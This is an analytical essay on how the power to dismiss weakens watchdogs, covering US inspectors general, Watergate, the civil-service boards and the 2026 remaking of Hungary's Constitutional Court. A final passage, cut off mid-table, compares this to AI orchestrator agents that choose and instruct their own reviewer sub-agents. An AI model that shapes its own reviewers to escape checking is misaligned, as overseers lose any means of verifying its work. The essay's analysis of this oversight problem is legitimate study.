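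Thomas declined to join the part of the opinion that reserved the questions about specialised courts and the Federal Reserve.

Congress still has some ways to limit the president's influence over these agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. A supermajority rule could force the president's appointees to win over a member from the other party, but only if he leaves one in office. A quorum rule would let the Senate paralyse a commission by refusing to confirm new members, but it would also let the president do so by dismissing current ones. These rules can stop an agency from acting for the president, but they can't make it act when he wants it to do nothing.

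### Madison's chain and his rule about appointments

A year after he argued in *The Federalist 51* that departments should have little part in choosing one another's members, Madison wanted every executive officer to depend on the president. The two positions are compatible if the first applies between branches and the second within one. Both also protect the will of its own that Madison thought each department needed. If senators could veto dismissals, executive officers would have a reason to please them, and the executive would lose some of its independence.

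This is a good defence of the Decision of 1789 as Sotomayor understands it, since it explains why the Senate should have no vote on dismissals. It is a weaker defence of Roberts's conclusion, because a law that lists permissible reasons for dismissal does not let Congress dismiss an officer or give it any other direct power over her future. Roberts replies that such an officer will come under Congress's influence anyway, because Congress controls her budget. That is plausible, but Congress also controls the budgets of officers whom the president can dismiss at will.

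The two positions do conflict when an office inside the executive has the task of checking it. Madison faced this problem a few days after the main debate, when the House discussed the comptroller of the Treasury, who decided whether claims on public money were lawful. He said that these duties were partly judicial and that there might be strong reasons why such an officer should not serve at the president's pleasure. Both opinions in *Slaughter* claim his support. Roberts points out that Madison's actual proposal gave the comptroller a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", so the president could still dismiss him. But the comptroller would also have needed the Senate's consent for each new term. Madison deliberately made this officer depend on the Senate as well, which suggests that he did not think dependence on the president alone was right for every executive office.

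The Federal Trade Commission mostly polices companies, so ending its commissioners' protection from removal differs from removing El Salvador's constitutional judges, who reviewed the government's own acts. Still, commissioners with secure tenure could also check the president by refusing to open a case against his opponents or to drop one against his friends. People the commission treats unfairly can still go to court, before judges the president cannot dismiss, though Gorsuch noted that many will lack the money to fight.

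Madison's chain also makes the president dependent on the community, but voters can hold him to account only if they can find out what his officers have done. An inspector general who investigates those officers supplies some of that information. If the president can dismiss the inspector at will, the inspector depends on him, and that dependence can weaken the president's accountability to voters because it may keep them from learning what they need to judge him.

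## What removal at will does to watchdogs inside the executive

The president can also dismiss watchdogs inside the executive other than inspectors general. President Nixon's order in October 1973 to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him greatly influenced American law on such watchdogs.

### October 1973

In May 1973 Nixon's attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed the law professor Archibald Cox to investigate the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and any offences by the president's staff. Richardson had negotiated the terms with the senators considering his own confirmation. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties".

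Cox demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations, and a court of appeals upheld the demand. Nixon offered a senator's summary of the tapes instead, and Cox refused it. The next day, Saturday 20 October, Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post, though accounts differ on whether he resigned or Nixon dismissed him. The next in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, signed the letter dismissing Cox. Bork believed the order was valid. He had meant to resign afterwards, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the department's sake.

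Richardson and Ruckelshaus had promised congressional committees that they would not interfere with Cox, and Bork had made no such promise. A judge later held that promises to the Senate had no legal effect, but they seem to have mattered more that night than the regulation did.

Nixon needed only one of the three to agree, so the refusals did not save Cox. But they showed the public that the government's two most senior lawyers would rather lose their jobs than carry out the order. Western Union's Washington office counted 71,000 telegrams about the dismissal in 36 hours, and members of the House introduced at least 22 impeachment resolutions. Bork had abolished Cox's office on 23 October, but under this pressure he restored it within three weeks, with Leon Jaworski in charge. Under one new protection, the president needed the consensus of certain congressional leaders to remove the prosecutor,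 even for an extraordinary impropriety.

Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Nader v. Bork* on 14 November 1973 that Cox's dismissal was illegal because the Justice Department had to obey its own regulation. He called the brief abolition of the office "a ruse". But he did not reinstate Cox, since Cox had not asked for his job back and was returning to Harvard. Jaworski took the fight over the tapes to the Supreme Court and won, and Nixon resigned in August 1974.

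The investigation survived partly because of circumstances that a later president might not face. Nixon's opponents controlled both houses of Congress, and he had an obvious motive for removing Cox. The law also helped. Because the attorney general had appointed Cox, Nixon had to find an official willing to dismiss him, and each one he asked could publicly refuse.

### Seventeen inspectors general

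Congress created inspectors general in most departments in 1978 to audit spending and investigate misconduct, an idea that grew out of Watergate. The president may remove them without proving any fault. In 2020 Trump dismissed two, saying he had lost confidence in them. The Washington Times (2025) traces a 2022 law to those dismissals. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed, case-specific reasons. This gives Congress time to object, but the president can still remove inspectors at will.

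On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice. Each got a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the president's personnel office sent the emails, and agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to buildings and networks. So the officials the inspectors had been checking carried out the removals, and Trump did not need consent from anyone who had promised to protect the inspectors.

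Eight of the 17 inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*, 2025). That reasoning is fair about what the inspectors themselves lost, but the notice was for Congress, which lost its chance to hear the reasons before the posts were empty. Senators asked for those reasons afterwards but had received no answer by the time of the ruling, according to CBS News. Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until after *Slaughter*, and in July 2026 the two sides were preparing to ask for a final judgment.

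The inspectors' offices kept their staff, so audits did not stop, but the offices' leaders changed. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general for Veterans Affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to the secretary of the department she would investigate.

### Boards that could not decide

In the same weeks, Trump dismissed the head of an agency that protects civil servants and members of two boards that hear employment disputes.

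| Body | What it checks | Dismissed | Without a quorum | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Special Counsel | Retaliation against whistleblowers and campaigning by officials on duty | Hampton Dellinger, its only head | No quorum needed | Its effort to halt mass dismissals |
| Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) | Dismissal and discipline of civil servants | Cathy Harris, its chair | April to October 2025, about six months | Rulings on appeals from its own judges |
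| National Labor Relations Board | Private employers and unions | Gwynne Wilcox, a member | January to December 2025, about 11 months apart from short court-ordered returns | Rulings on appeals from its own judges |

Dellinger had quickly used his powers against the new administration. In February 2025 he told the MSPB that the government might have unlawfully dismissed several probationary workers, who are usually in their first year or two in the job, and the board halted their dismissals. On 1 March, as Fortune (2025) reports, a judge found Dellinger's own removal illegal. Within days, an appeals court let the removal take effect, and he dropped his case. The US trade representative, a member of Trump's cabinet, later became acting special counsel, and the office closed the probationary workers' complaints.

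Those workers had few other options because their own rights to appeal are narrow. The MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) counts 3,535 of their appeals that its regional judges decided in the year to September 2025. The judges dismissed 3,498, the parties settled 37, and nobody got a ruling on whether the firing was justified. Most of these appeals would probably have failed under any board. Dellinger's removal therefore mattered a great deal to the workers, because he could ask the board to act on their behalf.

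The MSPB's regional judges kept hearing cases while the board had no quorum, but the board could not review their decisions. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, explains that this affected the two sides differently. An employee who lost could go straight to a federal court. If she won, the government could freeze the case by petitioning the board, although the judge could order her return to work in the meantime. By September 2025 about 1,300 petitions were waiting, according to Mondaq.

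The labour board is a different kind of check, because it mostly protects private workers from their employers. While the board was unable to rule, an employer that lost before one of its judges could appeal and so delay paying or rehiring workers. The Supreme Court issued emergency orders that let the dismissals at both boards stand, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump's power over the federal bureaucracy*.

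### How the effect spreads downwards

When a president can dismiss the head of a body that protects other officials, those officials become easier to dismiss too. Immigration judges, for example, are Justice Department employees who check the government by deciding whether it may deport someone. In 2025 the department dismissed two of them, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, claiming a constitutional power to do so regardless of civil service law. A judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) overturned both dismissals. In March 2026 the board's two members threw out those decisions and held that the attorney general's use of this power left the board without jurisdiction. They then applied the same reasoning to 11 more immigration judges. In June the federal appeals court that reviews the board's decisions agreed to hear the case with all its judges.

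The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's case, so the president can now remove members of the MSPB at will. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the administration has also removed job protection from the lawyers who draft the board's decisions, and concludes that federal employees no longer get an impartial hearing there. That conclusion is persuasive where the government claims a constitutional power to dismiss, because the members have already accepted the claim. It is less clear in ordinary disputes over absence or poor work, where the president has no obvious interest.

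In the model d > p × V, an official refuses an unlawful order if the value she places on doing her duty (d) exceeds the probability of losing her post (p) times the post's value to her (V). If her agency would dismiss her with probability 0.3 and appeals reinstate half of the officials it dismisses, p is 0.15. If she values her post at 10 and doing her duty at 2, her expected loss is 1.5, so she refuses. Without an appeal, her expected loss is 3, so she obeys.

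The real protection may have been weaker than in this example. In fiscal 2025, the MSPB's judges reversed the agency in 52 of the 518 appeals they decided on the merits, excluding cases against the government's personnel office, which are nearly all about pensions. But the parties settled about 700 other appeals, and agencies may have dropped some dismissals they did not expect to survive an appeal.

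Some dismissed employees can still get their cases heard in court. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled for Mary Comans, the dismissed chief financial officer of the disaster relief agency FEMA, and upheld Congress's power to protect officials below the top level. The government had told the Merit Systems Protection Board that it could not hear her case, and then told the court that only the board could. Baker and colleagues warn that this route works only when the government relies on the Constitution alone and gives no reason under the civil service laws.

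### Vacancies and acting officials

A president can weaken a watchdog without dismissing anyone. The MSPB had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, because members' terms ended and nobody replaced them. Trump nominated replacements, but the Senate never voted on them. By the end, about 3,700 petitions were waiting. In those years the special counsel, Henry Kerner, recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for attacking Democratic candidates in official appearances. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026) notes that she kept her job partly because the board had no quorum. Presidents of both parties have neglected watchdog posts. The State Department had no confirmed inspector general from early 2008 to 2013, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

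An acting official fills a vacancy without a Senate vote and usually knows that the president can replace her at any time, which gives her a strong reason to be careful. In 2025 the acting inspector general of the Education Department, René Rocque, told Congress that officials were obstructing her investigation of staff cuts. Trump then replaced her. He also replaced the acting heads of two other inspectors' offices. The law requires him to choose acting replacements from people who already work in an inspector general's office, which rules out the department's managers but leaves him a wide choice.

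The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) warns that agencies could be unable to act if presidents dismiss officials faster than the Senate confirms replacements, because some regulatory powers cannot pass to an acting official. But the government loses little when the Merit Systems Protection Board cannot rule, since a dismissed civil servant stays dismissed in the meantime.

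### Rules on party balance

Many of these bodies have a party limit like the Federal Trade Commission's. At the MSPB no more than two of the three members may come from one party. The board's only two members in early 2026, Kerner and James Woodruff, were both Republicans, so the third seat could not go to another Republican, and it was still empty in April. The board needs two members to decide a case, so it could not decide one when either member stepped aside over a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Government found that this happened in about 40% of employees' appeals against decisions by the board's judges. In those cases the judge's decision stood. A spokesman said that the board had dealt with many of these cases early to clear its backlog, and that the rate was not typical.

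*Slaughter* makes the legal future of party limits uncertain. The National Law Review argues that a president who may dismiss members freely should arguably be free to nominate anyone he likes, subject to the Senate. But Congress has long set qualifications for offices. Even if the limits survive in court, they may achieve little. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that any president can now leave the other party's seats vacant, as Trump did at the Federal Trade Commission. The limits cap his own party's seats, which matters only if he wants more than a bare majority.

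### Who watches the watchdogs

Defenders of removal at will reply that a watchdog nobody can dismiss may abuse its power. The White House called the inspectors general it dismissed in 2025 "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". American experience gives the defenders' argument some support. Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999, after prosecutors whom presidents could not easily stop had spent years and many millions of dollars investigating administrations of both parties. In 2024 a panel of inspectors general found that a colleague, Joseph Cuffari of the Department of Homeland Security, had committed misconduct.

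If the administration had evidence of abuse, the 2022 law gave it an easy way to present that evidence to Congress, though with a 30-day delay. It presented none. The dismissals also spared Cuffari, one of only two inspectors general of cabinet departments to keep their posts. Concern about abuse therefore doesn't explain which inspectors general were dismissed.

The reply also relies on Congress and the voters to hold the president to account, as they quickly did in 1973. In 2025 Congress did much less. Senators of both parties protested the dismissals of inspectors general, but the Senate soon began confirming their successors. It confirmed Woodruff in a single 51–47 vote on about 100 nominees, according to FedManager's *MSPB Quorum Restored after Confirmation of James Woodruff*. Hamilton had expected public examination of each nominee to shame presidents into choosing well, which a vote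 on 100 people at once can hardly do. The public reaction was also smaller than in 1973, perhaps because nobody could point to one investigation that the 17 dismissals were meant to stop.

Secure tenure may have helped Kerner act independently as special counsel. Trump had appointed him but could remove him only for faults listed in law, and Kerner recommended dismissing one of Trump's closest advisers. On the MSPB, where the president had already removed one member without cause, Kerner joined the ruling that left immigration judges without an appeal. The two jobs raised different legal questions, and he may have believed he was right both times, so the comparison proves little by itself.

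His work also shows how late voters may learn what a watchdog knows. In November 2021, a year after the election, his office reported that 13 senior officials had illegally campaigned for Trump while on duty. The report has since disappeared from the office's website.

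## Protected terms, entrenchment and the restoration of captured courts

Lawmakers use several devices, such as Kerner's fixed term as special counsel, to keep a government from controlling the people who check it. The table shows which of three routes to control each of five court devices might close.

| Device | Limits selection? | Limits dependence? | Limits changes in the number of seats? |
|---|---|---|---|
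| Long terms without renewal | No | Yes, while the term lasts | No |
| Staggered terms | Slows it | No | No |
| Election by a supermajority | Yes, unless one party has the votes | No | No |
| Appointment split between branches | Yes, unless one party controls them all | No | No |
| Selection by lot | Only within the pool | Partly | Makes extra seats worth less |

Four of the five do not fix the number of seats, so a government can enlarge the court instead of waiting for judges' terms to end. Germany guarded against this in December 2024, when parliament wrote the Constitutional Court's 16 seats and its judges' single 12-year terms into the constitution. Until then an ordinary law had set both, so a simple majority could have changed them.

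### How the devices fail

A long term without renewal removes a judge's hope of reappointment, which lowers p in the model d > p × V. But the protection depends on how large a majority is needed to end the term early. András Baka's fixed term at Hungary's Supreme Court did not protect him from a parliament that could amend the constitution.

Staggered terms work only if vacancies come one or two at a time. Five of the 15 seats on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal fell vacant within about five weeks in late 2015, which is partly why both sides fought so hard over them. Even a well-spaced schedule becomes uneven when judges die or resign, unless their replacements serve only the rest of the original term, but Poland and Hungary give replacements full terms.

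A supermajority rule can fail in two ways. If no party has enough votes, the result may be deadlock, as on Spain's judicial council. Drafters who fear deadlock add a fallback, which removes the reason to negotiate. If one party has enough votes alone, the rule does not restrain it, so a two-thirds rule protects a court only under an electoral system that seldom produces two-thirds majorities. In each of Hungary's five elections from 2010 to 2026, one party or alliance won two-thirds of the seats. In 2026 the winner took 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, and Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the 2022 result was almost the same with the parties reversed.

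Branches can split appointments by each filling a share of the seats or by each controlling a step in the process. In Italy, the president, parliament and the highest courts each choose five constitutional judges. In Poland, the Sejm elects the judges and the president swears them in. Giving each branch a step lets one stop the other, which can hold up lawful appointments as easily as bad ones. Dividing the seats avoids that problem but fails when one party controls the branches. *"Good" Court-Packing?* (Daly, 2022) describes how Turkey rebuilt its judicial council in 2017 with six members named by the president and seven by parliament. President Erdoğan dominated parliament, so he effectively chose all 13.

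Selection by lot is the least tried of the five for high courts. One American proposal that Daly reports would make all 179 federal appeals judges associate justices of the Supreme Court, add them to the nine sitting justices, and draw panels of nine at random, usually for two weeks at a time. Adding four judges to this pool of 188 would shift the average panel by only about a fifth of one seat, whereas adding four seats to a court of nine can change its majority. A party whose appointees filled 60% of the pool would still be in the minority on about a quarter of the panels. The government also can't know which judges will hear its case, so it gains little by threatening one of them.

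The outcome of a lottery still depends on who fills the pool and who runs the draw. Venezuela's tribunal dismissed 400 lower-court judges, and a draw among their successors would not have helped. Poland began assigning cases by computerised draw in 2018, but the justice ministry ran the software and for years refused to publish how it worked.

### Protection for the wrong people

These devices protect whoever holds the seat, however they obtained it, which makes them useful for entrenchment. Orbán's government in Hungary used them extensively in this way.

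*Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) identifies long terms for the heads of judicial and oversight bodies as one pillar of Orbán's system, and cardinal laws, which only two-thirds of parliament can change, as another. The constitution reserved about 35 subjects for cardinal laws, including parts of tax and family policy. A later government with a simple majority could not have changed Fidesz's rules on them.

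The budget shows how the protections could work together. A Budget Council, whose members Fidesz had chosen, could veto the state budget. If parliament had not adopted a budget by the end of March, the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could dissolve it. Three or four people with secure terms could therefore have forced a new election without breaking any law.

Péter Polt was prosecutor general for most of the Orbán years, and critics accused him of shielding Fidesz from corruption cases. In May 2025 parliament elected him to the Constitutional Court and made him its president. His 12-year term would have run until 2037, into the second parliament after the one elected in 2026.

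### Hungary's 17th amendment

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 and ended 16 years of Fidesz government. Magyar gave President Tamás Sulyok and other senior appointees until 31 May to resign, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian government's planned constitutional change paves way to remove president* (2026). The president's role is mostly ceremonial, but he signs laws and can send them to the Constitutional Court first. Sulyok led that court from 2016 until parliament made him president in 2024.

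Sulyok refused to go. On 29 May he asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, and he also asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use a constitutional amendment to end an official's term. Fidesz parliaments had chosen all 15 of the court's judges, but on 19 June seven of them asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and Polt took the case off the agenda. The Hungarian news site 444 reported that seven withdrawals were enough to freeze the case, and that it had heard a draft ruling in Sulyok's favour already existed.

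The withdrawals may have been proper, since several judges had worked under Sulyok. They also fit Helmke's finding in Argentina that insecure judges turn away from a government that has lost power. Either way, one party had chosen every judge on the court, and the court did not protect that party's president.

The government published its draft amendment on 22 June, and parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session. Spike (2026) reports in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* that Tisza threatened to impeach Sulyok if he did not sign within five days. The political scientist Péter Techet told The Insider, in *Принятые в Венгрии поправки обяжут президента уйти*, that the speaker of parliament would take over the president's powers during an impeachment and could then sign the amendment. Sulyok's term ended on 19 July.

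One sentence of the amendment ended the president's term the day after the amendment took effect. Other provisions restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which Fidesz had abolished, and cut new judges' terms from 12 years to nine, without renewal. The amendment also reduced some of the government's own power over the court by letting the judges elect the court's president again and restoring their power to review tax and budget laws, which Fidesz had removed after losing a case.

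Fidesz asked the court to annul the amendment, but most of the judges held that they had no power to review it. Polt and a few others disagreed. Respekt's *Porušuje maďarský premiér Magyar ústavu?* explains that Fidesz itself had limited the court to checking whether parliament had followed the right procedure, because earlier judges had made governing difficult. Fidesz wanted the limit to protect its own amendments, but in 2026 it left the party's appointees without a remedy.

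Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz minister, was the first judge to leave. The Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi says in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026) that the new majority removed Hende because he had spent 12 years in parliament. Polt and three others over 70 left on 1 September. On 15 September parliament elected five judges by 137 votes to 6, four to fill those seats and one to replace the deputy president, Ágnes Czine, whose term was about to end.

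| Date | What changed | Chosen before the 2026 election | Chosen after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Nothing yet | 15 | 0 |
| Late July | Pál Sonnevend replaces Hende | 14 | 1 |
| 1 September | Polt and three others leave | 10 | 1 |
| After 15 September | New judges fill those four seats | 10 | 5 |
| Mid-November | Czine's term ends and her successor joins | 9 | 6 |

On 2 November the judges elected Sonnevend president of the court for three years. The winner needs the votes of more than half the members in a secret ballot (Origo, *Megvan az időpont*, 2026), so even if all five new judges voted for him, he needed at least three votes from judges chosen under Orbán. Sonnevend, a law professor, had criticised Orbán's constitution in print. According to 444's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026), Fidesz called his nomination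 as a judge illegitimate, though a former Fidesz minister praised him.

With n = 15 and f = 6, the earlier judges outnumber the new ones by three, and two more replacements would reverse that. The Spanish news agency EFE counts five more judges who will turn 70 by 2028, so the judges chosen since April will probably have a majority by then, about as quickly as Fidesz got one after 2010. Local analysts regard the new judges as independent, and one was legal director of Transparency International Hungary, so calling them loyal to Magyar would go too far. But Tisza elected them without needing opposition votes, as Fidesz had elected its own. The new rules have also made the court's vacancies less evenly spaced, because six nine-year terms will end within months of each other in 2035, except those of judges who reach 70 first.

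### Comparison with the law of 2012

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) called the plan "reminiscent" of Fidesz's lower retirement age for ordinary judges. In both cases a general rule about age removed people the government wanted gone, and Magyar had said openly that he wanted Polt out. The Constitutional Court objected in 2012 that Fidesz's law gave judges no transitional period, while the four judges in 2026 had about six weeks.

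The differences mostly favour the new government. The 2012 law cut eight years from the careers of about 274 judges and gave one official, chosen by the governing party, great influence over who replaced them. The 2026 amendment removed four judges by restoring an earlier age limit. According to Human Rights Watch, Fidesz had lifted that limit in 2013 so that five of its preferred judges could stay.

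This argument is weaker for Polt, who joined the court when it had no age limit and lost his post after little more than a year. The argument fails for Hende because no earlier rule barred long-serving former members of parliament, and applying the new rule to a sitting judge looks designed to target him. Polt has said he will complain to the European Court of Human Rights, where Baka won.

### The case for removing Sulyok

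Magyar argued that Sulyok had failed as guardian of the constitution and that voters had given Tisza a mandate to remove him. According to Gizińska, about 70% of Hungarians supported the removal. The legal scholar Nóra Chronowski made the fullest defence of it in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Parliament elected her to the Constitutional Court two months later, so she is not a neutral source, but her arguments can still be judged on their merits.

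Chronowski wrote that the measure was temporary, openly targeted and tied to restoring the rule of law. Sulyok was free to stand again. In 2025 he had signed, without comment, an amendment that gave a constitutional basis for banning the Budapest Pride march, and he went to the Constitutional Court only when his own post was at risk. She added that Fidesz had ended officials' terms, including Baka's, in the same way.

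His record, as she says, is a good reason to doubt his motives, but a check can be worth keeping even when the person who holds it is self-interested. The freedom to stand again was no use in a parliament where Tisza had two-thirds of the seats. The precedents also count against her, because Hungary lost at the European Court of Human Rights for ending András Baka's term as Supreme Court president early, and at the EU Court of Justice for doing the same to its data protection commissioner.

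An opinion piece in the left-leaning daily Népszava, *Miért helyes Sulyok Tamás eltávolítása?*, argues that the president's duty to guard the democratic working of the state is partly political, so parliament may judge his failure on political grounds. The legal scholar Péter Hack had objected that Hungary's president has had no political responsibility since 1990 and that nobody could dismiss him on political grounds. Hack's argument is stronger, because a majority that may dismiss a president for failing to resist its predecessor may also dismiss one for resisting the majority itself, and the majority decides which has happened.

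The hardest question is whether the government had another option. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the constitution already allowed impeachment. But impeachment required proof of a deliberate breach of the law, and Sulyok's silence probably wasn't one. The Constitutional Court would also have conducted the trial, and seven of its 15 judges had just declined to hear a case about him. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, thought the removal might be justified in exceptional circumstances if no milder measure would do, but said the government had not given enough reasons.

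The government had reason to fear Sulyok, who could have sent each of its laws to judges chosen by his own party. But he had not yet blocked anything when it decided to remove him. It could have waited to see whether he would, or written a rule with stated grounds and a hearing. Zsolt Enyedi, a political scientist at the Central European University, called the removal inelegant but in keeping with a change of regime. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) considers it perilous but necessary.

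The Venice Commission's opinion has not come in time to help settle the matter. The commission began under an urgent procedure, then postponed the case to October and, at the government's request, widened it to cover the planned new constitution. In late November it expected to adopt its opinion at its session of 11 and 12 December (Sereg 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*). The pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet complains that this is almost five months after Sulyok left (*Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya*, 2026). The complaint is reasonable, although the opinion will not be binding and could not have returned him to office.

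Parliament had elected András Baka during the summer to succeed Sulyok. Fidesz had removed Baka from the Supreme Court with a provision much like the one that removed Sulyok, as The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* recounts.

### Poland without a supermajority

Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm. It needed three-fifths of the votes to override a presidential veto, or 276 if everyone voted, and two-thirds to amend the constitution. President Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, stayed in office until August 2025, when Karol Nawrocki, also backed by the party, succeeded him. The coalition could not replace the president because Polish voters elect him, whereas Hungary's president depended on parliament for his post.

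In 2024 parliament passed a law to let judges again choose the 15 judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary. Duda sent it unsigned to the Constitutional Tribunal, where the previous majority had chosen every judge. That autumn he did the same with two laws on the Tribunal itself, so its judges were to rule on a reform of their own court. Nawrocki vetoed a later version of the law on the council. A constitutional amendment that would have replaced all the Tribunal's judges and staggered the new terms could not pass without votes from Law and Justice.

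The coalition therefore used the powers it had. In March 2024 the Sejm passed a resolution declaring that the three disputed judges were not members of the Tribunal, and the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. These steps had no clearer legal basis than Szydło's refusal to publish in 2016, although by 2024 the Tribunal was much further from the one the constitution describes. The Sejm also left vacancies open until March 2026, when it elected the six judges. Nawrocki swore in only two of them, which brought the Tribunal to 11 members, the minimum for a full bench. It could then decide major cases again, but the coalition's choices had little weight.

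The judges appointed through the council since 2018 are a larger problem because there are at least 2,500 of them and they have decided many cases. The Venice Commission advised in October 2024 that parliament should not annul all the appointments at once. It said judges needed individual assessment, although the law could sort them into groups. The government's plans partly followed this advice. Judges who had taken a first post after their training would generally keep it, and most of those who had been promoted would return to their former courts.

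Sorting judges this way is reasonable, because a trainee who wanted to be a judge had no other council to apply to, whereas a judge seeking promotion could have waited. But any such law needs Nawrocki's signature. In November 2025 he refused to appoint or promote 46 judges and said he would not promote judges who questioned others' appointments. An ambitious judge now has a reason to accept the contested appointments, whatever she thinks of their legality.

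The council's four-year term ended in May 2026. The 2017 law lets the Sejm choose the council's judicial members, so the coalition now had the power it had condemned. It could lessen the contradiction by electing the candidates judges had chosen in their own vote, but the law would not require the next Sejm to do the same.

### Can court-packing be a repair?

Daly asks whether a government may break the norm against packing courts to restore democracy. He treats restoration after a slow decline as different from both ordinary reform and the end of a dictatorship, because people disagree about whether anything needs repair. He uses the word "good" for such packing as a provocation, and accepts after criticism that "better" and "worse" would be more accurate.

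Argentina is his best supporting case. When elections returned in 1983, the Supreme Court consisted of judges who owed their posts to the military regime. President Raúl Alfonsín made it known that he would remove them, and they resigned. He replaced them with respected jurists who had no ties to him. The new court struck down a ban on remarriage after divorce. It also ruled against the president who had appointed it, rejecting his government's claim that an economic emergency allowed it to cut pension payments without Congress.

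Turkey's case is more mixed. In 2010 voters approved reforms that enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 permanent and four alternate members to 17 and let individuals complain to it. By July 2014 the court had found violations of rights in 165 judgments, and it had overturned bans on Twitter and YouTube. After the 2016 coup attempt the government purged about 4,000 of the country's 21,000 judges, and the Constitutional Court approved the removal of two of its own members. Daly's conclusion that the enlargement was not the main cause of the decline seems right, but the enlarged court's early success did not enable it to resist that decline.

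The strongest objection is that opponents will copy the method. Carlos Menem enlarged Argentina's court seven years after Alfonsín's purge, and Néstor Kirchner forced out Menem's appointees after 2003. Daly partly blames Alfonsín, who pressured judges to leave instead of impeaching them and did not explain why the step was exceptional. But Daly concedes that the causal link is uncertain, because Argentine governments had purged the court five times between 1946 and 1976 and Menem might have enlarged it anyway. Repeated changes to a court's membership also damage the law. Later Argentine judges avoided building on rulings by judges whom a president had forced out, so each court started with little settled case law.

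Supporters in the United States, such as the political scientist Jan-Werner Müller, answer that one side has already stopped observing the norm, and that restraint by the other side only rewards this. The argument is persuasive where the first side really has captured a court, but much weaker where the capture is disputed, since each side will accuse the other of it. Braver thinks the risk that the next government retaliates is unacceptable in a country as polarised as the United States.

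Daly proposes five considerations for judging such reforms. The table applies them to the two countries.

| Question | Hungary, 2026 | Poland, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Has democracy declined enough to need repair? | Yes, after 16 years in which one party chose nearly every checker | Yes, although the constitution of 1997 is still in force |
| Did the government state its purpose and call the step exceptional? | Yes, and it named the people it wanted gone | Yes, but partly through resolutions of doubtful legal effect |
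| Was there a milder option? | Disputed for the president, more likely for the judges | Few, because presidents blocked most laws |
| Was the process open and inclusive? | No: five days of consultation and one party's votes | More so, with parliamentary debate and European advice |
| How likely is a repeat by opponents? | High, since any two-thirds majority can copy it | Lower so far, since little has changed |

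He warns against treating these as a checklist. A government that insists on a perfect process may miss the short period in which reform is possible, and Poland's experience suggests the harm this can do, even though its coalition had little choice. He also thinks a public promise never to repeat the step may help, but such a promise is easy to make, and a later government has no reason to feel bound by it.

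A stricter test is whether the reformers gave up power they could have kept. Kirchner passes it fairly well, because he gave up two nominations by cutting Argentina's court from nine seats to five. Hungary's amendment passes in part, because Tisza gave up the choice of the court's president and let the judges review its budgets. But the amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years, counting past service. According to Magyar Nemzet, this will exclude 22 of the 52 Fidesz members from the next election and nobody from Tisza, which is a new party.

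The same test will apply to how judges are chosen under the new constitution that Magyar has promised. Tisza can use its own votes to restore the pre-2010 nominating committee, on which each party had one vote, but it would then need its opponents' support to elect the next judge.

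## AI agents that create and configure their own checkers

An AI orchestrator can usually choose its own reviewer with a single command, in the middle of the task the reviewer is meant to check. By comparison, Tisza needed to win an election and hold two-thirds of parliament to choose five judges.

An orchestrator agent creates sub-agents through the harness, the software around the language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model plans the next step, and the harness carries it out and returns the outcome to the model. Many harnesses for coding agents include an action that launches a sub-agent. The orchestrator picks a model or accepts the default, writes the task in ordinary sentences, and lists the tools and files the sub-agent may use. The sub-agent usually starts without the orchestrator's conversation. It returns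 a written answer, and the orchestrator decides what to do with it.

A sample prompt in *Adversarial Review* (2026) has one agent launch three reviewers at once. Each gets the original request, the proposed code changes and the same fixed instructions, and must accept or reject the changes. The reviewers work independently, without seeing one another's answers, and a fourth agent then considers all three answers. But all four agents depend on the agent that launched them for their instructions and evidence.

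### Six powers over a reviewer

The table matches each of the orchestrator's decisions to a power in government.

| What the orchestrator decides | Power in government | Earlier example |
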